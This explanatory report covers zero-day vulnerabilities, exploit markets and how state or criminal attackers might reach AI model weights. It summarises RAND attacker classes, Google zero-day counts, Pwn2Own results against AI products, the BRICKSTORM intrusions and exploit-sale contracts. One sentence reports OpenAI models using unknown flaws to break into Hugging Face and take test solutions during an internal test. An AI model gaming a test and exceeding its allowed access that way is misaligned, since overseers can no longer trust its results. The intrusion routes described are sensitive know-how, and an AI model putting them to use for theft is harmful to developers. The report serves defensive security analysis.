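# Zero-day exploits, their markets and state stockpiles, and the theft of AI model weights

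## What is a zero-day, and how does it figure in the theft of model weights?

A zero-day is a flaw in software or hardware that the vendor does not know about, so no patch for it exists. The name refers to the zero days the vendor has had to fix it. Security researchers look for these flaws and write code to exploit them. Some report their findings to the vendor, while others sell them, mostly to governments and the companies that supply them. Some governments keep a stock for espionage and sabotage. A zero-day lets its holder break into a computer even when the owner has installed every available update. Stuxnet, the operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four. AI developers are a newer target because their networks hold the weights of their models.

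Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers produce them by running a training algorithm over an enormous amount of data on thousands of specialised chips, at a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished file avoids that work and expense. According to Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a thief would still need only the computing power to run the model, which they priced at under half a cent for roughly 750 words of text, and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network, which a thief might work out from the weights themselves. The thief can also run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that stolen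 research ideas help only someone who has the chips, data and engineers to act on them, whereas a weight file works at once. The defender's one natural advantage is that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes a copy in progress easier to notice or block.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is working code or a method that takes advantage of the flaw. The most important kind here is remote code execution, which means running the attacker's code on a machine over a network. The attacker can then read files, collect passwords and try to reach the next machine.

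One exploit is often not enough, because modern systems put several barriers between an attacker and anything valuable. For instance, a flaw in a web browser may give the attacker control of only the browser, so they need a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. A sequence of exploits that each get past one barrier is called an exploit chain. In Operation Triangulation, which came to light in 2023, attackers used a chain of four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company.

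An n-day is a vulnerability that has become public, usually together with a patch, but remains open on machines whose owners have not updated. A zero-day becomes an n-day once it is disclosed. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL software that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, as a zero-day for months before its disclosure in 2014. Heartbleed did most of the damage it is known for as an n-day, after the patch came out, because so many systems remained unpatched.

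Definitions of "zero-day" vary. Nevo and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, define it as a vulnerability that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has yet identified or mitigated. Google, whose analysts publish a yearly count, defines it as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. The two definitions overlap heavily but differ in two cases. An unused exploit in a government's stockpile is a zero-day under RAND's definition but does not appear in Google's count. Google does count a flaw that attackers are already using while the vendor works on a fix, but RAND puts it in a separate category.

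RAND's definition is more useful for studying the theft of weights because it includes unused exploits, which matter a great deal here. But it also makes zero-days much harder to count. Google's Project Zero team keeps a list of zero-days caught in use, which shows an average of about 30 a year from 2014 onwards. Nevo and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound, since some uses go undetected. No comparable list exists of the zero-days that governments and brokers are holding back.

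### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* provides terms for describing which attackers could carry out which attacks. It draws on a literature search for real attacks and on interviews with 32 experts: 14 staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, along with government specialists, people from the security industry, former AI company staff and two experts on insider threats.

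*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attacker can run unauthorised code, abuse existing credentials, undermine the access control system, or bypass it, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights. The other categories cover attacks specific to AI software, unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, electromagnetic leakage), physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. A vector qualified for the list if there was evidence of real use, if a majority of the experts who commented on it called it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that never became public. Zero-days belong to the category for running unauthorised code, though an attacker might also use one to steal credentials or compromise a supplier. In most cases, one open vector is enough to compromise a developer, however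 well it has closed the others.

The authors then sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
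| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but hold access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people with varied expertise | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

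These are rough thresholds along a continuum. A class describes an operation, so one intelligence agency can run operations in more than one class. According to Nevo and colleagues, the top cyber-capable nations can each mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while only a handful of efforts ever receive OC5-level resources. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The budget column covers only the specific operation. A state that has already paid for an exploit can reuse it at little extra cost, so a modest operation by a rich agency may use tools that the operation's budget could not have bought.

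Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the classes. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, an SL2 system most opportunistic professionals, an SL3 system crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading states. The definition of SL5 is more cautious, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024 the authors thought no developer could yet reach SL5. Each level is defined by its outcome and has a benchmark, a list of protective measures that the authors and their experts judged to be roughly the minimum for that outcome. They warn against treating the benchmarks as a formal standard.

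### Four ways to run code on someone else's machine

Nevo and colleagues list four vectors under "Running Unauthorized Code" and order them roughly from the easiest and least valuable to the hardest and most valuable.

The easiest attacks exploit flaws that already have a patch, on systems that nobody has updated. The breach of LastPass, which stores its customers' passwords, began on an employee's personal computer, where a media program still had a flaw that let attackers run their own code more than two years after the patch came out. Toolkits such as Metasploit, built for legitimate security testing, also let a person with very little skill try a long list of known flaws against a target.

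The next step up is a flaw that someone has reported but the vendor has not fixed, or has only partly fixed. Installing updates promptly does not protect against such a flaw, because no adequate update is available. One example is PixieFail, a set of flaws that researchers found in January 2024 in open-source start-up firmware. Many manufacturers had built this firmware into their machines, and each had to ship its own fix. The flaws became public before all of them had done so. In the meantime, an attacker who already had access to the local network could use the flaws to run code remotely.

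The next method is to use an individual zero-day, which the attacker either finds or buys (for $10,000 to $2.5 million, according to prices RAND collected). The defender has no patch and is less likely to notice the attack. An attacker can study a particular target, identify some software or interface it relies on, and find or buy a flaw in that. Alternatively, the attacker can acquire a flaw in something nearly everyone uses, such as a phone's operating system, and count on the target using it too. Flaws in such widely used software are harder to find and worth more, and large organisations invest in them because they can use them in many operations, though each use risks somebody noticing and the vendor issuing a patch.

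The last vector is direct access to zero-days at scale, meaning a standing supply of undisclosed flaws, including many that other people found. A state can create such a supply by legally requiring researchers to report flaws to it first, or by covertly gaining access to security researchers' private discussions. The authors list this vector separately because they think an attacker with 50 zero-days calls for a very different defence from an attacker with two.

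They scored the feasibility of every vector for every class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores for running unauthorised code were as follows.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched flaws on systems not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported but not fully patched flaws | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale (direct access) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

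A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. It is easy to misread what this probability refers to.

The score refers to a single operation by one attacker of the given class against one target, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance and ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 per cent (one minus 0.8 to the tenth power). Real attempts against the same company would not be independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a low score is still little reassurance to a company that expects many attackers.

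The table's scores are for an average technology company with only the widely available protections of SL1. A developer with a serious security programme should be harder to attack than the scores suggest, but the table doesn't show how much harder.

An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker usefully closer to the weights, even if several other barriers remain. Running code on a random company laptop with no relevant permissions does not count. The 5 that OC4 gets for individual zero-days is therefore a claim that a standard state operation would very probably get a useful foothold this way, not that it would have an 80 per cent chance of stealing the weights.

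The number also combines three separate conditions: the flaw exists in the target's systems, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to, given the cost and the risk. For OC3, a class that includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, the number describes whichever actor is best at the attack in question.

In the table, the score for individual zero-days jumps from 2 to 4 between OC2 and OC3. A lone professional (OC2) will usually fail, while a well-funded criminal group (OC3) will more often than not succeed. For zero-days at scale, the jump comes between OC3 and OC4, which is roughly the line between criminals and states. The experts still gave OC3 a 2 for zero-days at scale, above the minimum score of 1 they gave it for several more exotic vectors, such as armed break-ins.

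Although the authors rank zero-days as the harder route, OC3 and OC4 attackers both score higher on individual zero-days than on flaws that are public but only partly patched. This is probably because an attacker who relies on partly patched flaws needs the target to have one, while a group with the skill to find zero-days, or the money to buy them, can seek out ones that affect the systems the target runs.

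### How much weight the scores can bear

These scores are rounded expert judgements from 2024, not measurements. Experts gave initial estimates, commented on the draft scores, and then debated them in person at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors and were encouraged to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so Nevo and colleagues describe the result as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a mathematical average.

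They also rejected any claim that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times. This is sensible, but in practice it can only raise scores, because documented attacks can show that a score is too low but not that it is too high.

The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks, except for direct access to zero-days at scale. Opinions differed widely on that vector, as they did on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Across the whole list, the experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker classes. The 4 and the 5 for bulk access by states are therefore among the least certain numbers in the four rows, yet the case for the most expensive defences depends on them more than on any of the others. The experts were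 also split over the defences. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

Nevo and colleagues suspect that the scores are too low. Many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any estimate based on known cases would leave most of them out. This is plausible, and the long-hidden operations that later came to light support it. But outsiders cannot check what the experts said, and the experts' profession inclines them to take state attackers seriously. It seems fair to treat the scores for OC1 to OC3 as reasonably solid for their date, and the OC4 and OC5 scores for bulk access as informed guesses.

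The framework is not entirely consistent about the security level at which a developer should start defending against zero-days. It generally assigns a protective measure to the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the relevant vector. By that rule, individual zero-days would come into play at SL2 and bulk access at SL3. The summaries of the levels introduce both one level later. At SL3 a developer must assume that attackers have zero-days, and at SL4 that they have large numbers of them. The benchmarks were adjusted in several rounds of consultation and were never presented as derived from the scores alone. Still, a developer that reads only the summary of SL2 could conclude that it doesn't need to defend against zero-days, even though the table gives an OC2 attacker at least a one-in-five chance of using one successfully.

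The paper's age is also a problem. It uses an asterisk to mark attack vectors whose nature could change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks. None of the four vectors for running unauthorised code has an asterisk, but that judgement predates the AI bug-finding tools of 2025 and 2026.

### The 2026 list

RAND followed up with a report on protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They kept the nine categories and the exact definitions of OC1 to OC5 and SL1 to SL5, and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones mostly reflect how an idea can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

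Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, though, list three entries under running unauthorised code, where the earlier framework had four. They keep patched flaws, partly patched flaws and individual zero-days, but omit direct access to zero-days at scale. They describe 38 of their 44 vectors as inherited from the earlier framework, which also had 38 in total. The two sets of 38 cannot be the same, because the newer list lacks both direct access to zero-days at scale and password cracking.

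One possible reason for the omission is that each candidate for the later list had to call for defences distinct from those against other vectors. Someone could argue that a large number of zero-days calls for more of the same defences as a few, though RAND took the opposite view in its 2024 report. The omission is weak evidence that RAND has changed its mind about states, because the later list concerns a different asset, which an attacker can often steal with much cruder methods. The fourth entry is still worth keeping for anyone concerned with weights.

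There are also no newer scores to compare with the old ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for their full results, but that appendix is about compartmentalizing information, and their list of tables includes no table of scores.

The figure given in 2024 for how long a zero-day lasts was a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a flaw and its detection by an outside party. The figure given in 2026 is a mean of 6.9 years until public disclosure. Both come from the same RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart published in 2017, so the higher figure isn't evidence that zero-days now last longer. A mean well above the median usually indicates that a minority of flaws stay secret for a very long time.

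## Which parts of an AI developer's network can a zero-day open?

An AI developer normally keeps its weights on servers in a data centre, and an attacker on the internet has to get through several other systems to reach them. They might start with an edge device or an employee's laptop, move on to the servers that manage logins and machines, and finish on the computers that train or run the model. Layouts differ between companies, and an attacker can skip a stage if a later one is exposed. All of these systems run software, so a zero-day could open any of them, but some would give the attacker much more than others.

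Google's yearly count of exploited zero-days gives a rough idea of where attackers use them. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 exploited in 2025. Of these, 43 were in products for organisations rather than individuals, the highest number and share so far, and 21 of the 43 were in security and networking products. Operating systems accounted for 39, including 15 on phones. Browsers made up less than 10 per cent, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. The authors think browsers have become harder to exploit, but they also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding.

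Google counts flaws rather than attacks, which inflates the phone total because some of the phone exploit chains discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws. The flaws were also spread widely. Twenty vendors had just one exploited zero-day each, so a developer can't protect itself by watching only a few notorious products.

### Edge devices

Edge devices, such as firewalls and the VPN gateways that let staff connect from elsewhere, sit where a company's network meets the internet. They have to accept traffic from outside to work, so an attacker can often reach them without tricking an employee.

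An attacker who controlled a VPN gateway would be inside the network perimeter. They might collect passwords as people log in and try to reach machines that outsiders can't see. But the gateway wouldn't hold the weights, and in a well-segmented network it wouldn't be allowed to connect to the servers that do.

Charrier and colleagues found that 14 of the 90 zero-days affected edge devices, but they think the real number is higher. Companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on ordinary computers to record what programs do and flag suspicious behaviour. Most edge devices don't have it, so an intruder is less likely to set off an alarm, and investigators find less evidence afterwards. Google's count therefore probably misses the most zero-days on the devices with the worst monitoring. Despite this likely undercount, edge devices and security appliances accounted for just over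 half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups.

A zero-day in an edge device may be useless on its own. In late 2025 Google obtained an exploit chain for a SonicWall remote-access appliance that combined two patched flaws with one zero-day. The zero-day gave complete control of the appliance, but only to someone already running code on it. Installing the earlier patches would have stopped this version of the attack, although an attacker with another way to run code on the appliance could still have used the zero-day. SonicWall had released one of those patches without a public identifier for the flaw, so customers may not have realised how important the patch was.

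### Staff phones and laptops

An attacker who controls an employee's phone can read messages and may be able to intercept or approve login requests. A laptop usually gives the attacker more access, because they can use whatever internal systems the employee is logged in to. Neither device is likely to contain the weights of a leading model, because the files are too large and most staff have no reason to copy them. An engineer's laptop may still be a good route to the weights if the engineer can log in to the training cluster.

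The same devices are more directly useful to someone who wants research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer's know-how is spread over source code, documents and messages, and can't be isolated as one file. An intruder who reaches only a few laptops and mailboxes could therefore steal much of it without getting any weights.

In one disputed case, hackers may have used a phone zero-day against people connected to an AI company. iVerify (2025), a mobile security firm, reported very rare crashes on iPhones belonging to people in politics, media, government and AI companies. It said such crashes are typical of zero-click attacks, which need no action from the victim, and it found a previously unknown flaw in Apple's software. *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (Axios, 2025) reported that hackers may have targeted six phones this way. Apple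 strongly denied that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, according to *iMessage flaw may have allowed for zero-click targeted attacks* (Orr, 2025). Ordinary bugs can also crash a phone, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Attackers don't always need a zero-day for this step, as a better-established case shows. In 2026, self-spreading malware infected more than 170 software packages that developers install. OpenAI confirmed that the malware had compromised two employees' devices and that the attackers had stolen a limited amount of credential material, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026).

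### Identity servers, virtual machines and containers

Identity servers control who can log in to what. They include the directory of staff accounts and the single sign-on service, and many companies also keep a vault for the passwords that administrators and programs use. An attacker who takes over these systems can act as almost anyone in the company, including the people who work with the weights. They are probably the most useful part of the network to capture, because the attacker can then use ordinary logins and may not need another exploit. Controlling them wouldn't get the attacker into a system with separate accounts, or past a rule that a second person must approve each transfer.

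Many companies run their servers as virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor lets one physical computer run several virtual machines at once, each behaving like a separate computer. Whoever controls the hypervisor, or the server that manages it, can copy any of these virtual machines and the files on their disks. Security software inside a virtual machine can't be relied on to detect the copying, because it happens outside that machine. The attacker gets only the machines under that hypervisor's control, and can't read encrypted files without the key.

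Containers also keep programs apart, but they share the host computer's operating system. An attacker who takes over a program in a container can use only what that container can reach. They need another flaw, one that allows a "container escape", to control the host and its other containers. AI developers often run models in containers, and a shared host could hold both an exposed application and something much more valuable, such as model weights.

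### The software that trains and serves models

A computer that runs a model has to hold some or all of the weights in a form it can calculate with. During training, the software also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An attacker who can run code on one of these machines with enough privileges can therefore read the weights, which makes these machines the most direct targets in the network. The attacker would still have to move the weights out of the network, and might get only a fragment, because developers split large models across many chips and sometimes several machines.

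Some other AI software doesn't need a copy of the weights. An AI gateway, for example, passes a company's requests to models that may run elsewhere. An attacker who controls the gateway could steal the keys the company uses to access those models and read the prompts, which might include source code.

According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's analysts tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. More than 1,500 became public in 2026, when monthly disclosures for all software doubled. Half of the 2026 flaws were in agent orchestration frameworks such as Flowise and Langflow, which connect models to tools and data. Software for running and serving models, such as vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, accounted for 212. Nearly a quarter of those came from interfaces that didn't check who was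 using them or from servers that outsiders could induce to make requests on their behalf. The analysts warned that flaws like these could let an attacker get past a firewall and extract checkpoints.

The totals depend heavily on what counts as AI software. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, includes 3,127 flaws in graphics drivers and AI hardware, or 51.4 per cent of its total. Most of these are memory errors that can let an attacker gain extra privileges or escape from a container. The report's categories overlap, since their percentages add up to more than 100, but the result suggests that a list of AI applications alone misses much of what an attacker could target on a training cluster.

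Google's analysts confirmed that attackers had used only a handful of the 2,076 flaws. One was a LiteLLM flaw that gives control of the host and access to credentials, and two were in Langflow. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Both are ordinary criminal aims that don't require any interest in the weights.

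The low number of confirmed attacks is about what one would expect. Help Net Security reports that attackers exploited 0.23 per cent of all vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, and at that rate 2,076 flaws would produce about five cases. AI software therefore doesn't look unusually safe or unusually popular with attackers, though one can infer little from these figures about flaws that nobody has reported. A leading developer may also run its own serving software, for which outsiders have no count of flaws.

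### AI products at Pwn2Own

The hacking contest Pwn2Own shows more directly what skilled people can find. At the contest, the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's bug-buying programme, pays researchers to demonstrate working exploits against widely used products. Vendors then have 90 days to release patches before the organisers publish the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*.

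Pwn2Own first included AI products, six of them, in Berlin in 2025, and contestants made twelve attempts against four. Trend Micro explained that contestants had to run code of their choice to win, so a clever prompt wasn't enough. Kovacs's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) reports a total of 28 new flaws and $1,078,750 in prizes, including $140,000 for attacks on AI products. Seven of the flaws were in those products, according to TheNote's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025).

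In May 2026 the organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin offered 13 AI targets, and contestants attempted ten. Childs (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that the whole contest produced 47 new flaws and $1,298,250 in prizes. The results in Childs's three daily posts add up to about 26 new flaws and $496,000 in prizes for AI products. The table groups these results by product. Some flaw counts are minimums because the daily posts don't give a number for every entry.

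| Products | What they do | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Gives containers access to graphics chips | 1 new flaw, $30,000 | 2 new flaws, $75,000 |
| NVIDIA Triton Inference Server | Serves models | 4 new flaws, at least $45,000 | No attempts |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | Converts models between formats | Not a target | 3 new flaws, $42,500 |
| LiteLLM, LM Studio, Ollama | Run models or route requests to them | No attempts | At least 11 new flaws, $153,750 |
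| Chroma, Redis | Store data for AI applications | 2 new flaws, $60,000 | 2 new flaws (Chroma), $20,000 |
| Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and Claude Desktop | Write code or carry out tasks on a user's computer | Not a target | At least 5 new flaws, $205,000 |

AI products' share of the new flaws rose from a quarter to more than half, but the organisers had also roughly doubled the number of AI targets, so the rise isn't good evidence that the products became less secure. The results show that small teams could break current versions of many of these products when they had a reason to try.

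Contestants exploited the Container Toolkit in both years, and it is probably the entry most relevant to weight theft. TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) explains that a successful attack could give access to the host, but the attacker would first need some access to the container environment. The coding tools run on engineers' computers, so they belong to an earlier stage of an attack. TrendAI traced their weaknesses to developer tools with too much power and to misplaced trust between the agents and their users, who may have to approve risks they can't judge.

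Some of the successful attacks used known flaws, including all four that worked against the Claude products. Those four earned prizes but didn't add to the count of zero-days. A year earlier, one team broke into Triton with a flaw that NVIDIA knew about but hadn't patched (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*).

The largest prizes went to more traditional targets. In 2025, contestants exploited VMware's ESXi hypervisor for the first time at the contest, with one team winning $150,000 and a second exploit earning $112,500. In 2026, a researcher won $200,000 for an ESXi exploit that could also run code across the boundary between customers sharing the same hardware. The highest prize for a single AI exploit that year was $50,000. The organisers set the prizes, so the amounts are only a rough guide to difficulty, and the large cloud providers mostly use other hypervisors. Still, a developer that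 relies on virtual machines to keep attackers away from its weights should not assume that their isolation is unbreakable.

### Thefts from technology companies

In real intrusions, only a small part of the attack may depend on the zero-day. Operation Aurora is the best-known early example. In January 2010 Google announced that attackers from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had targeted at least 20 other large companies. The security company McAfee, which named the operation, found that the attackers had used a zero-day in Internet Explorer to take over the computers of employees who visited a malicious page. The attackers then looked for the systems where companies kept their source code.

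A more recent set of intrusions began at the edge of the network. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign against American law firms, software providers and technology companies, and attributes it to a suspected China-linked group. The intruders installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, mostly on appliances that couldn't run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, and went undetected for 393 days on average.

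In several cases the intruders moved from a network appliance to the servers that manage virtual machines, using valid passwords they had probably captured on the appliance. In at least two cases they copied the virtual machines that held the company's identity servers or password vaults. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. They then used legitimate logins to open internal code repositories and download the source code. They also read developers' and administrators' email. Patching the original flaw would not have revoked the passwords they already had.

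Investigators could show that a zero-day let the intruders into at least one victim's network. For many other victims they couldn't tell how the intruders got in, because the intrusion began before the earliest surviving logs. They found signs of early activity on several other edge devices, but no definite proof of an exploit. Some of these cases may well involve zero-days missing from Google's count.

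Zero-days can also help an attacker who is already inside a network. Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues found that a group that notably overlaps with the one behind BRICKSTORM had exploited a flaw in Dell's recovery software for virtual machines since at least mid-2024. The group used the flaw to move between systems and keep its access. The investigators couldn't confirm how the group first got in.

The stolen source code may lead to further zero-days, because someone who can read a product's code is more likely to find flaws in it and can then use them against the product's other customers. Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Google's Mandiant security business, told SecurityWeek that his team believes the attackers are doing this. Charrier and colleagues say only that the stolen material could be used this way. Neither account identifies a particular zero-day that came from the stolen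 code, so this remains a plausible suspicion. If it is right, a break-in at a supplier could make an AI developer easier to attack.

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took test solutions, according to OpenAI (2026).

None of these accounts describes the use of a zero-day to steal an AI model's weights. Such a theft could still have happened elsewhere, and it can be hard to reconstruct one when logs are missing, as they were in the BRICKSTORM cases. Stolen source code is the closest precedent here, but an imperfect one, because engineers download code every day and a repository is usually far smaller than a leading model. An intruder could partly make up for the difference in size by copying slowly, since one terabyte spread over 393 days is only about 2.5 gigabytes a day.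 By the end, though, the developer might well have released a better model.

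## What do zero-days cost, and who sells them?

An attacker who wants a zero-day in any of these systems can search for one or buy one. Whoever finds a flaw can report it to the vendor for a reward, sell it to a broker or government contractor, or offer it on a criminal forum, and that choice largely determines who uses it. Brokers advertise payouts of millions of dollars for a way into an iPhone, while criminals ask about $50,000 to $100,000 for a zero-day in corporate equipment.

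### Where researchers sell flaws

Many software companies run bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws. The company then releases a patch, so the flaw soon loses most of its value to attackers. Flaws sold to the Zero Day Initiative also end up with the vendor. Miller (2007) wrote in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* that vendors didn't normally pay for flaws in their own products, but listed a $500 reward from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Apple now pays up to $2 million for an exploit chain comparable to those that spyware companies use, and bonuses can take the reward above $5 million.

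An exploit broker buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments and their contractors. These customers want the flaw to stay secret, because a patch would make the exploit useless. Brokers keep roughly 15 per cent of the price, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from court records, leaks, news reports and old price lists. It collects prices that are otherwise scattered, but it gets some dates wrong, so its figures need checking against the original sources.

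Some contractors find flaws themselves and sell exploits directly to governments. Commercial surveillance vendors sell the use of an exploit as a service. According to a price list leaked in 2016, the Israeli company NSO Group charged $500,000 to install its Pegasus spyware and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones. Together, that comes to $115,000 per phone, far less than a complete phone exploit chain costs, presumably because NSO could use the same chain for many customers.

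Anonymous sellers advertise exploits on criminal forums. The security company Kaspersky counted 547 offers to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024, about half of them for zero-days or newly disclosed flaws, and warned that the market is full of scams. The Russian security company BI.ZONE found that exploits fell from 18 per cent of forum advertisements in 2025 to 13 per cent in 2026, according to CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026). Prices have stayed level, so BI.ZONE doesn't think demand has fallen. It thinks sellers moved to private channels after several large forums closed, which would mean that public listings show a shrinking part of the trade.

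### The seller's problem

Miller, a security researcher, had tried to sell two exploits himself, and his paper still explains well why this trade is awkward. The main difficulty is that a seller can't prove an exploit works without risking giving it away. If the seller demonstrates it on their own computer, the buyer can't tell whether the seller has tampered with the machine. If the seller uses the buyer's computer, the buyer can record the attack and work out how to repeat it.

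Even describing a flaw can reveal enough for a buyer to find it without paying. If a researcher says that a particular file-transfer program has a flaw that can be reliably exploited without logging in, a competent buyer would know to search the small amount of code that runs before login. Saying which version introduced the flaw is also risky, because the buyer can compare that version with the previous one.

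Sellers also have to hurry, because a flaw can lose nearly all its value overnight, usually without warning, if someone else reports it or an unrelated update blocks the exploit. Yet one broker told Miller that high-end sales typically took one to two months and sometimes more than four. Researchers had to approach possible buyers one at a time, often without knowing who those buyers really were.

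There was also no market price to refer to. Miller concluded from the figures he could find that a fair price for an Internet Explorer flaw might be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. One US agency offered him $80,000 for a Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version of the system, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another had offered $10,000 for the same exploit, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

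The buyer also takes a risk, because a researcher who sells an exploit still knows how it works and can secretly sell it again or report the flaw to the vendor under another name. A contract can require a refund, but the buyer would have to prove who leaked the information, possibly in a foreign court.

Miller suggested some partial remedies. A researcher can publish a cryptographic hash of the exploit, a short fingerprint that later proves they had it on that date without revealing its contents. This stops a buyer from claiming the discovery, but not from using the exploit. The two sides can also meet in person, where the buyer installs fresh software on the seller's hardware, and the seller attacks it over a direct cable and then takes the hardware home. As a last resort, a seller who suspects theft can threaten to publish the flaw, which would make it worthless to both of them.

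### Testing, instalments and maintenance

Later contracts reduce these risks by spreading the payment over time. The best evidence comes from emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance vendor. In 2013 the company bought an exploit for Adobe's Flash player from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian researcher, for $45,000. It paid half at first and the rest in two equal monthly instalments. It paid for a later Flash exploit, priced at $39,000, in instalments of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. If the buyer can stop paying once a patch appears, instalments move part of the risk of early discovery to the seller. They also give the seller a reason to keep quiet about the flaw.

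Toropov's sales were non-exclusive, so he could sell the same exploits to other customers. Exclusive rights cost more. In 2024 a forum seller asked about $30,000 for an exploit for Fortinet's remote-access software, or about $60,000 for exclusive rights. Asking prices are negotiable. Hacking Team paid $95,000 for an exclusive Windows exploit that the seller had first priced at $150,000, and $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000.

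An exploit may also need maintenance. An ordinary software update can break it even if the vendor hasn't noticed the underlying flaw, and sellers sometimes find a way round a patch meant to fix the flaw. Some contracts therefore include support after the sale, much like those for business software.

### The Trenchant case

A recent criminal case shows these terms in unusual detail. Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became Trenchant's general manager. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight of the company's exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, reports in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that the contracts were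 worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million.

The journalist Kim Zetter used court papers to describe the terms of Williams's sales in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Williams used the name "John Taylor" and signed a separate contract for each tool. The first contract, in April 2022, was for about $240,000, and another, in December 2023, was for $2 million. In June 2025 he agreed to sell a tool for $300,000 plus two later payments of $100,000. The remaining five contracts must have totaled roughly $1.3 million, an average of about $250,000. The buyer generally tested the code before making the first payment and owed more if the exploit kept working. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

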